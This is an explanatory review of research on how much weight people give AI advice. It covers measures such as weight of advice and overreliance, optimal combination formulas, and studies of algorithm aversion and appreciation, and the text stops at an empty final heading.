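# Human deference to AI advice: when people give it too much or too little weight

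## What does it mean to defer to an AI, and how is deference measured?

People now take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) on diagnoses, forecasts, purchases and personal troubles, and in many cases a person still makes the final decision. Researchers who study deference to AI examine how much this advice influences people, and whether good advice influences them more. People can err by ignoring advice that is better than their own judgment or by following advice that is wrong. Psychologists had already studied both errors in advice between people, and research on AI advice takes much of its method from their work.

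*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 200 people each judged whether sixteen hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Paid crowd-workers had written the fake ones. Participants gave an initial answer for each review, rated their confidence, and then saw the AI's prediction. For example, a participant who had judged a review genuine might see that the AI predicted it was fake. She could then keep her answer or change it, and she earned 12 cents if her final answer was correct. About half of the participants received only the AI's prediction as advice.

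Deference means forming or changing a judgment because an advisor said so, rather than because one has checked the reasons. Suppose someone is judging whether a hotel review is fake, and an AI disagrees with her. If she switches to its answer because the AI said so, she defers. But if the AI highlights the words behind its verdict, and she rereads the review and switches because she notices that it praises the hotel without a single concrete detail, then a reason the AI helped her find has persuaded her. Both cases appear in the data as a changed answer. They are easiest to tell apart when the answer is easy to check, as with a proposed route through a maze. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve joint decisions when they let people verify the AI's answer, but that explanations rarely allow this. When an AI gives only a verdict or a number, most of the shift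 toward its answer is probably deference.

Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, while reliance is whether people act on that party's advice. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank advisor but follows the advice anyway because it still looks like the best option.

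Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing behaviour, because people's attitudes towards an AI are only loosely related to whether they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) had 52 people diagnose an invented disease in computer-generated creatures under two sets of conditions. Median trust in the AI was 3.38 in both groups, but when the AI was wrong, one group made the wrong diagnosis significantly more often than the other.

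A person can use an AI without deferring to it, for example by consulting it every day and discarding most of what it suggests. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses a forecasting game with 69 participants to distinguish whether people obtained an AI's forecast from how much weight they gave it once they saw it. When getting the forecast took an extra step, some participants never tried, and others tried and failed.

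### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard method for measuring deference is the judge-advisor experiment, in which a person (the "judge") answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes a classic version with human advisors. Thirty students first estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. In a second round, they saw each question again, along with their own earlier estimate and that of another student, whom the computer drew at random from a pool of fifty. They then gave a final estimate. Nobody told them the right answers during the experiment, but a small bonus for each final estimate with a better than average accuracy score gave them a reason to use the advice well.

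From the three numbers one can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In Yaniv's sample item, the student's first estimate for the canal is 1905 and the advisor's is 1830. If the student settles on 1885, she has moved 20 years out of a possible 75, so the weight she gives the advice is 20/75, or about 0.27. The weight would be 0 if she stayed at 1905 and 1 if she adopted 1830. The average weight in the experiment was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave the advice less than half the weight on average. Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the evidence behind their own opinion but not the evidence behind someone else's.

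The weight records movement and is silent on whether the movement was wise. The canal opened in 1869, so in this one case a weight of 0.48 would have landed on the truth, and full deference would have left the student further off than she began. (What weight advice deserves over many cases is a separate calculation.)

The measure needs the person's first estimate because a final answer close to the AI's doesn't show how far the person moved. As *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, they may have started far away and moved a long way, or started close by and hardly moved.

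Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice makes a study less realistic, because outside the laboratory people often see the advice before they have formed a view. An experiment on predicting re-arrest compared answering first with seeing the advice first. Its original investigators found no clear difference in accuracy, but Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), who reanalysed the experiment in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think that conclusion needs another look. Johnson used a compromise in which participants diagnosed all the cases alone, then saw the same cases in a different order with AI advice. The weakness of this design is that some people would change some answers on a second look even without advice.

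The ratio can be undefined or fall outside the range 0 to 1. If the advisor also says 1905, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the advisor says 1904 and the student changes her answer to 1900, the weight is 5. If she moves away from the advice, the weight is negative. Researchers commonly change negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, which hides the fact that some people moved away from the advice. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) truncates weights this way and reports that doing so usually affects fewer than 5% of cases.

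Even when the weight of advice is well defined, a weight of zero is ambiguous, because it can mean that someone rejected the advice or that they took it as confirmation of their own estimate. In their first experiment, Schultze and colleagues asked 27 students for the distances between European capitals, then gave them advice that differed from their first estimates by 5% to 75%. When the advice was closest, the students kept their estimates about 80% of the time, which counts as a weight of zero. But their confidence also rose most in this case, because they had treated the advice as confirmation.

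Averaging the weights adds another problem, because a mean of 0.5 can come from a group in which everyone moves halfway toward the advice or from one in which half ignore it and half adopt it. *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) proposes estimating the weights by regression, a statistical method that fits them across many answers at once instead of dividing one difference by another for each answer.

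### Yes-or-no decisions

When the only possible answers are "fake" and "genuine", a person cannot move partway toward the AI's advice, so researchers count how often people switch answers. Only disagreements are informative. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that if the person and the AI both say "genuine" from the start, there is no way to know whether she relied on the AI or on herself. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed advice only when it contradicted the person's first answer, after a pre-study with ten students in which nobody changed an answer that the AI had confirmed. This saves time but misses any effect of agreement on confidence.

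Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Two shares, both from Schemmer and colleagues, capture how well a person avoids these errors:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the AI's answer. A low share means a lot of underreliance.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer. A low share means a lot of overreliance.

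Not every study counts this way, so two papers can report different rates of overreliance for identical behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten looked only at whether the final decision matched right or wrong advice. That older rule counts people as overreliant if they give a wrong answer, hear the same wrong answer from the AI and stick with it, even though the advice changed nothing. Johnson's overreliance figure also includes such cases.

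In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw the AI's verdict without explanations had a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 72%. This means they gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one about 30% of the time, and a right answer for the AI's wrong one about 28% of the time. The similar rates suggest that they tended to keep their own answers whether or not the AI was right, although the paper takes the 72% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice to a high degree.

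### Level and discrimination

The level of deference is how often, or how far, a person follows advice, whatever its quality. Discrimination is how much more often the person follows right advice than wrong advice. In the previous example, the level was just under 30% and discrimination was close to zero.

Suppose two users, Ruth and Colin, each initially disagree with an AI in 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in 60 of them and the user in the other 40. Both users follow the AI 60 times, but Ruth mostly follows it when it is right, while Colin's choices are unrelated to whether it is right.

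| | Follows AI when it is right | Follows AI when it is wrong | Level | Discrimination | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 54 of 60 (90%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 60% | 75 points | 88 |
| Colin | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 60% | 0 points | 52 |
| Colin, after a pep talk about AI | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 80% | 0 points | 56 |

A study that reported only how often people switched would find no difference between Ruth and Colin. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this measure the switch fraction and defines it as the number of switches to the AI's answer divided by the number of initial disagreements. The last row shows how a higher score can mislead anyone testing a remedy. The pep talk raises Colin's score slightly because this AI is right more often than he is when they disagree, but he is no better at telling good advice from bad. With a worse AI, the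 same pep talk would have lowered his score.

This problem arises in real experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice improved the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the effect of explanations on following the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, participants overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The study could have missed a small difference, but it gives no evidence that explanations helped people spot the errors. The results of the hotel-review experiment were slightly better. With highlighted words, people followed right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time. That gap is still small, and the rise in relative AI reliance only just reached the usual threshold for statistical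 significance.

Guo and colleagues turn the distinction into a way of dividing up losses. They define the level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the person's own. Then they compare three scores:

- the best score an ideal decision-maker could reach by choosing between the person's answer and the AI's in each case
- the best score that same ideal decision-maker could reach if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did
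- the score the participants actually got

The drop from the first score to the second measures how much is lost by following the AI's advice too often or too rarely, and the drop from the second to the third measures how much is lost by following it in the wrong cases.

They applied this to an earlier experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected overreliance, and the participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept the AI's answer, and a general warning to trust the AI less would have done little to fix that.

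The goal, then, is calibrated deference, which means deferring more when the advice is more reliable. A calibrated person defers more to a good system than to a poor one, and defers more to the same system in cases where it is more likely to be right. Someone could do the first but not the second if, for example, she knew that a program was right 80% of the time but not which of its answers to doubt.

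### Choosing, revising and rating

Studies of how people respond to AI advice measure three different things. Some ask participants to choose an advisor before they see what it will recommend. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* comes close to this design, examining how people choose among AI advisors whose decisions and reasoning match their own in different ways. Such a choice shows which advisor people prefer, but not whether they would catch a particular mistake. Judge-advisor experiments record how people revise an answer after receiving advice, which is the closest of the three to deference as defined here. A third group of studies asks people to judge an advisor as bystanders, so they have no initial answer to revise. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), for instance, each participant evaluated four pieces of financial advice with different source labels.

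These three measures can disagree. A patient might say beforehand that she wants a human doctor, rate an AI's diagnosis as cold, and still shift her own estimate toward the AI's figure after seeing it. When two studies seem to contradict each other on whether people accept AI advice, they may have measured different things.

Many of these studies look for a label effect, a difference in how people respond to the same advice when it is attributed to an AI rather than a person. Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than advice from a person who is no more accurate. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it supposedly comes from an algorithm. Automation bias, a term from research on machine operators, is their tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing their own checking.

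A low weight on AI advice does not by itself show algorithm aversion, because people can also give little weight to advice from other people. In Yaniv's study, students gave other students' estimates an average weight of only 0.27. To show aversion, a study has to compare the AI with a human advisor who is no more accurate.

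## How much weight should AI advice get?

The weight that advice deserves depends on how accurate the person is, how accurate the advisor is, and how often they make the same mistakes. *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces the statistical method for calculating this weight to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 looked for the combination of two forecasts with the smallest error. The calculation needs a true answer to measure errors against, and many moral questions lack one.

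### Numerical estimates

Suppose a hospital planner estimates how many patients will arrive each day, and an AI does the same. Her typical error is 10 patients and the AI's is 5. (Typical error here means the standard deviation of the errors, written σh for the human and σa for the AI.) Both are unbiased, so over many days their overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If she gives the advice a weight of w, then

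final estimate = (1 − w) × her estimate + w × AI's estimate

Her final error mixes the two original errors in the same proportions. If those errors are independent, so that hers give no clue to the AI's, the average squared error is

(1 − w)²σh² + w²σa²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = σh² / (σh² + σa²)

For the planner, that is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. Her typical error falls to about 4.5, slightly lower than the AI's alone, because her errors and the AI's partly cancel. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the same formula for the judge-advisor experiment. They note that under this formula the judge should never ignore either estimate completely, as long as both contain some error and neither error is infinite.

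If she gives the AI a weight of only 0.3, her average squared error is 0.49 × 100 + 0.09 × 25 = 51.25, so her typical error is about 7.2. This weight is close to the average of 0.27 that Yaniv's students gave each other. She does better than she would alone, but gets only about half of the possible improvement. A weight of 0.3 would be right if the AI's typical error were about 15, three times its actual error.

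She doesn't need to use a weight of exactly 0.8, since 0.7 or 0.9 gives a typical error of 4.6. This leeway helps because people rarely know how accurate they are compared with an advisor. Bednarik and Schultze consider a judge who overrates her relative accuracy threefold, measured in squared errors. If our planner made the same mistake, she would give the AI a weight of 0.57 and have a typical error of about 5.2, which is still better than the 5.6 from a plain average of the two estimates.

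Errors are often correlated, because people and AI systems learn from some of the same evidence. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight becomes

w = (σh² − ρσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

*Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, derives this step by step. The average squared error gains a third term, 2w(1 − w)ρσhσa, and setting the derivative to zero again gives the best weight. With ρ = 0.5, the planner's best weight is (100 − 25) / (125 − 50) = 1, so she should adopt the AI's estimate and disregard her own. If she gives it a weight of 0.3 instead, her typical error is 7.9, compared with 5 for the AI alone.

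It may seem odd that her estimate becomes worthless when it is only moderately correlated with the AI's. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a model that explains why. They treat each estimate as an average of many small, equally informative cues from a common pool. In that model, a typical error half the size of hers means the AI has four times as many cues, and a correlation of 0.5 means that all of her cues are among them. Her estimate adds nothing because the AI has already used everything she knows. (At still higher correlations the formula gives weights above 1, which would mean moving past the AI's estimate, away from her own.)

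People who miss this overlap count the same evidence twice, an error that economists call correlation neglect. If the numbers are reversed, so that the planner's typical error is 5 and the AI's is 10, and she already has every cue the AI has, the right weight is 0. If she treats the AI as an independent second opinion, she gives it a weight of 0.2, and her typical error rises from 5 to 5.3. Amin and colleagues show that a weak AI can leave people worse off in this way even when its output is informative on its own.

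The overlap between human and AI errors varies by field. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made systematically different errors.

### Yes-or-no questions

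For a question with only two possible answers, what matters is how likely the AI is to be right when it and the person disagree. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Out of 100 cases, one would expect:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

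If an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a person is right on 70%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 38 of every 100 questions. The AI will be right on 24 of those 38, or about 63%. This is lower than its overall accuracy of 80% because the person's disagreement is evidence that the AI is wrong, and Bayes' rule lowers the probability accordingly. When they agree, they will be right on 56 of 62 questions, or about 90%.

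Correlated errors change these figures too. Suppose the accuracies stay the same, but the person and the AI are both wrong in 16 cases out of 100 instead of 6. The AI is then right in 14 of the 18 disagreements (78%). When the two agree, they are right only 80% of the time, less often than before.

If the person knows only the two accuracy figures, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever it differs from hers. She will then be right 80% of the time, as often as the AI. To do better, she has to know something about individual cases. Suppose she is 90% accurate on half the questions and 50% accurate on the other half, and she can tell which are which. If she keeps her own answers on the first half and adopts the AI's on the second, where it is 80% accurate, she will be right 85% of the time overall.

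The starting odds also matter. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of real cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A positive result from either one alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If both results are positive and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%.

### When one mistake costs more than another

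Suppose a forager thinks a mushroom is poisonous, but an AI app identifies it as edible. She and the app have the accuracies in the table above, and the two kinds of mushroom are equally common where she picks them. The app then has a 63% chance of being right, but she still shouldn't eat the mushroom, because there is a 37% chance that it's poisonous.

Call the benefit of acting on correct advice B, the cost of acting on wrong advice C, and the probability that the advice is right p. Acting is better than holding back if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that p has to exceed

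C / (B + C)

If being poisoned is 100 times as bad as a mushroom dinner is good, she should eat only if the chance that the app is right about this mushroom is at least 100/101, or about 99%. To reach that threshold against her own contrary judgment, the app would need to be right about 99.6% of the time. If the worst possible outcome were a nasty taste, half as bad as the dinner is good, the threshold would be only 33%. The chance that the app is right about this mushroom is 63% in both cases, so she should eat only in the second. The harm a mistake would do affects whether she should follow the advice, but not how likely the advice is to be right.

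This makes deference harder to measure. If the mushroom was edible, a study that recorded only whether she ate it would count her refusal as underreliance, even though she may have given the app's verdict the weight it deserved. To find out, researchers would have to ask her how likely she thinks it is that the mushroom is edible. Whether people do defer less when more is at stake is a separate, empirical question.

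Serious consequences can also make advice worth checking. If the forager risks only a nasty taste, she will eat the mushroom anyway, and a perfect test is worth about 0.18 dinners because it removes a 37% chance of a small loss. If she risks poisoning, she will throw the mushroom away unless she can test it, and the test is worth 0.63 dinners because it gives her a 63% chance of a safe dinner. A deadlier poison wouldn't make the test more valuable, because throwing the mushroom away is already safe. A surgeon deciding whether to remove a possible tumour has no such safe option, so the worse both mistakes become, the more another test is worth.

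Numerical estimates also require separating what to believe from how to act. If running out of beds is worse than having a few empty, the hospital planner should prepare for more patients than she expects. *Forecast combinations* reports a finding by Elliott and Timmermann that the best weights for combining forecasts depend strongly on how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and on whether the errors are skewed in one direction. Those weights are for choosing a number to act on, and her best estimate of how many patients will arrive doesn't depend on which error is worse.

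Some philosophers reject this separation of belief from action. According to a view called pragmatic encroachment, whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake for her. In *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), Jason Stanley discusses a woman who remembers that her bank was open on a recent Saturday. She seems to know that it will be open this Saturday if little depends on it, but not if she has a large bill to pay and almost nothing in her account, even though her memory is the same. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend the related view that if you know something, you can rely on it when deciding what to do.

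If they are right, two people could receive the same advice from the same highly reliable AI, and only the one with little to lose would come to know that it is true. This would affect what people can properly tell others on the AI's authority. It would not normally affect the probability that the AI is right, so the best weight would stay the same. That could change if we add Timothy Williamson's thesis that a person's evidence consists of what she knows. When the stakes are high, the forager might then no longer know that the app is right 80% of the time, and she would lose the basis for the 63%.

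Critics reply that the threshold already explains why the woman with the bill should go inside and ask about opening hours, without any change in what she knows. David Rose and colleagues tested the intuition behind such examples in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019) and found that stakes did not affect whether ordinary people said someone knew something. The dispute makes little practical difference to someone deciding whether to act on AI advice, since both sides would tell the forager to leave the mushroom alone.

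### Should advice replace one's own reasons?

The formulas treat advice as one more piece of evidence to combine with everything else a person has. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that a genuine authority's belief should instead replace a person's own reasons on the question. She calls this pre-emption and takes the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. On the rival total evidence view, a person weighs the authority's belief along with all their other evidence, though it may outweigh the rest.

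The main argument for pre-emption is about track records. If an advisor is more accurate than you and you can't tell which of its answers are wrong, overruling it because your own reasons seem strong is more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one. The person who is right 70% of the time is in this position with the AI that is right 80% of the time, so she does best by always adopting its answer. But the two views still differ on how confident she should be when she disagrees with it. If the AI's answer replaces her reasons, she should be 80% sure of it. If she adds it to them, she should be 63% sure. If an action requires 70% confidence, she should take it on the first view but not on the second. The calculation supports the second view, because her contrary opinion does make the AI's answer less likely to be right.

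Jennifer Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves people defenceless when an authority says something outrageous, because they have set aside the reasons they would use to challenge it. She thinks we should treat experts as advisors whose guidance we weigh, not as authorities who settle the matter.

The views differ most clearly when the person knows something the AI does not. Suppose a pharmacist's AI system clears a prescription, and 99% of the prescriptions it clears are safe. The patient then tells her that he once collapsed after taking a related drug, a reaction missing from his records. If such a history is 50 times as common among patients who would react badly as among those who wouldn't, the odds that the drug is safe fall from 99:1 to 99:50, a probability of about 66%. On the total evidence view, the pharmacist should use this figure, while on strict pre-emption she should stay at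 99%. If she uses the lower figure, she will presumably call the doctor even though the AI is still probably right.

A defender of pre-emption can answer that the AI is not an authority on this patient. For Zagzebski, a source is an authority only if deferring to it is more likely to lead to the truth than relying on oneself, and the pharmacist has good reason to doubt that here. This answer gives the right result, but only because the pharmacist first considers her own information and whether the AI had it, which is most of what the total evidence view requires.

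If the patient's collapse had been in the records the AI used, the 99% would already reflect it, and lowering the figure again would count the same fact twice. Her reasons would then add nothing, as the planner's added nothing when the best weight was 1.0. Pre-emption is therefore a good rule when the AI's advice already reflects what the person knows, while total evidence gives the right answer either way. But with many AI systems, people can't see what went into the advice.

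### How far people fall short

People often use private information badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. As the researchers suspected, participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's much the same weight each time, whether or not they had information it lacked. This tendency raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

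Giving AI advice a constant weight leads to errors when the best weight varies from case to case. A hypothetical shopkeeper always gives an algorithm's sales forecast a weight of 0.6 and her own a weight of 0.4. In an ordinary week, the algorithm predicts sales of 100, she guesses 90 without any particular reason, and sales are 100. Her final forecast is 96, so she has deferred slightly too little. The next week there is a street festival that the algorithm has no data on. It again predicts 100, she expects 150, and sales are 150. Her final forecast is 120, so she has deferred far too much.

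Balakrishnan and colleagues tested remedies for this problem. In their second experiment, telling people which information the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it worked. In the third, the researchers steered people away from averaging and toward using only their private information to adjust the algorithm's prediction, and error fell by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical reason to expect this last result. In a model where people's judgments contain random error, asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's prediction for information it lacks leads to better predictions than asking for their own forecast.

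Professionals make similar mistakes. A study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. Studying fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) attribute such underweighting more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to doubts about the AI. If so, persuading people that an AI is accurate would address the smaller part of the problem.

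The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures differences in performance in standard deviations, using a statistic called Hedges' g. People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The results depended heavily on which one that was:

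- When the human was better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46.
- When the AI was better than the human, the combination fell short of the AI alone, by 0.54.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. When the AI is better, that person can match it by adopting all of its answers, so the shortfall of 0.54 suggests that people did more harm than good on average when they departed from the advice. The effect sizes alone can't show how much of this came from deferring too little overall and how much from deferring in the wrong cases.

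Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. For fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. For bird pictures, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. If the errors on the bird pictures were independent, the person, the AI or both would have been right on about 95% of them, so to reach 90%, people must usually have known whose answer to choose. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

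People helped by newer AI still do worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. As of October 2026, it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers, so individual entries may contain errors. Still, the pattern matches the earlier one, and almost all of the studies are new.

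As AI systems improve, the right weight for their advice rises, and a habit that used to add little error starts to add a lot. The table shows this for the hospital planner from the earlier example, whose own typical error stays at 10, assuming the planner's errors and the AI's are independent.

| AI's typical error | Best weight | Planner's typical error at best weight | Planner's typical error at weight 0.3 |
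|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 2.5 | 0.94 | 2.4 | 7.0 |

The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions. If the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% while the person's stays at 70%, the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement goes from 63% to 89%. An experiment that found people deferring too much to a weak system may therefore be weak evidence that they defer too much to its successor. Amin and colleagues conclude from their model that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, letting the AI decide alone will eventually work better than giving its advice to a person. For example, if the planner sticks to 0.3, her typical error would be 7 even with a perfect AI, because 70% of her final estimate would still be her own guess.

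## Does advice count for more or less when it is labelled as AI?

The cleanest way to measure a label effect is to show everyone identical advice, then tell a random half that an algorithm produced it and the other half that people did. If one group's answers move further toward the advice, the label is the likely reason. Comparing real AI advice with real human advice can't isolate the label's effect, because the advice itself usually differs.

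### Identical advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran a series of such tests. In one, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw a suggested figure of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The suggestion was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier experiment, and the man weighed 164 pounds. Since averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully credit the figure either to people or to an algorithm. Participants gave the suggestion an average weight of 0.45 when they read that an algorithm had calculated it, and 0.30 when they read that it was other people's average guess.

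The effect recurred in three more experiments:

| Task | Participants | Weight with algorithm label | Weight with human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast the chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how a stranger would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the man's weight, with advice from an algorithm or one other participant | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

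Another 52 people in the last of these experiments chose their own advisor before seeing any advice, and 39 of them picked the algorithm.

Researchers in the field did not expect this. Logg and colleagues showed 119 of them the materials from the dating experiment and offered them a chance of a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, they predicted that people would give the human-labelled advice 0.14 more weight, but people gave it 0.12 less.

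Participants may have taken the word "algorithm" as a sign of quality. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 17,296 people, reports that people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality. The gap between the two labels in the photograph experiment was about as large. Inferring quality from a label can be reasonable, because someone who hears only that the advice came from "another participant" has little reason to think that this person is good at guessing weights.

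### Rivals to the algorithm

Participants in one experiment chose an algorithm less often when the alternative was their own judgment. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to estimate where a US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before making any estimate, participants chose whose answer would determine the bonus. Of those choosing between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves. Both groups were equally confident in the model, but people trusted their own future estimate more than a stranger's.

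When an experiment asks people to choose between an algorithm's judgment and their own, overconfidence can therefore look like algorithm aversion. Logg's task came from a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, which showed that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, but Logg's participants had seen none.

Logg and colleagues compared 70 professional forecasters who worked in US national security with 301 online participants. Everyone did the photograph task and then estimated the chances of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, but the professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, so they showed no special dislike of algorithms.

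This made their forecasts less accurate. When both groups received advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals made worse forecasts than the online participants, while with human-labelled advice the two groups did about equally well. But the comparison covers only three events, and the advice on one of them was poor. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016, and one did so on December 29. A forecaster who ignored that advice and answered 50% would have scored better than the advice.

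### When do people prefer a human?

People readily prefer an algorithm's advice to a random stranger's, but when the human is a doctor or a therapist, they often prefer the human. In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues propose that this is because people prefer AI only if they think that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example that meets both conditions. In a job interview or a medical consultation, by contrast, people want someone who will recognise what is particular about them.

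The data fit this pattern. Where both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and elsewhere they favoured humans by 0.50. This means that a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 58% of the time where both conditions held, and about 36% of the time elsewhere.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. The table shows average effects after the researchers removed eight outliers. Positive numbers mean a preference for AI, and the brackets show 80% prediction intervals, which should contain the true effect in four out of five new studies of the same kind.

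| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | 0.27 (−0.14 to 0.67) | −0.43 (−0.67 to −0.19) |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 (−1.12 to 0.17) | −0.36 (−0.87 to 0.15) |

Whether the task seems personal makes little difference when people doubt the AI's ability, but it reverses their preference when they think the AI is more capable than a human. But three of the four ranges include zero, so the result of a particular study is hard to predict even when both conditions are known. The comparison is also between studies, which differ in many other ways.

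The preference for AI was also stronger when the AI was a physical robot rather than software, when each participant saw only the AI or only the human, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. The finding about robots is doubtful, because *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 effect sizes from consumer research, found the most negative responses to robots and other embodied AI.

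A more serious limitation is that the newest articles Qin and colleagues included date from 2022, so few if any participants can have been judging ChatGPT or anything like it. If people now think AI is better than humans at more tasks, some of those tasks will have moved from the bottom row of the table to the top.

The reluctance seems to be fading. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 effect sizes from studies that compared responses to AI and to humans, with more than 119,000 participants. They found an average preference for humans of 0.15 standard deviations. This is small: a randomly drawn response to AI would be more favourable than a randomly drawn response to a human about 46% of the time. With other features of the studies held constant, acceptance of AI rose by about 0.02 a year, fast enough to close a gap of 0.15 in seven or eight years. *Not all AI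 is created equal* reports a slightly larger average aversion, 0.21, but one that has shrunk to almost nothing in the most recent years and is smaller in more realistic studies.

These averages cover more than deference to advice. In more than half of the effect sizes that Li and colleagues collected, the AI carried out a task itself. People accepted this kind of AI less readily than AI that only advised. Acceptance was also lower when the task involved a moral judgment or sensitive personal data.

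### Do preferences predict behaviour?

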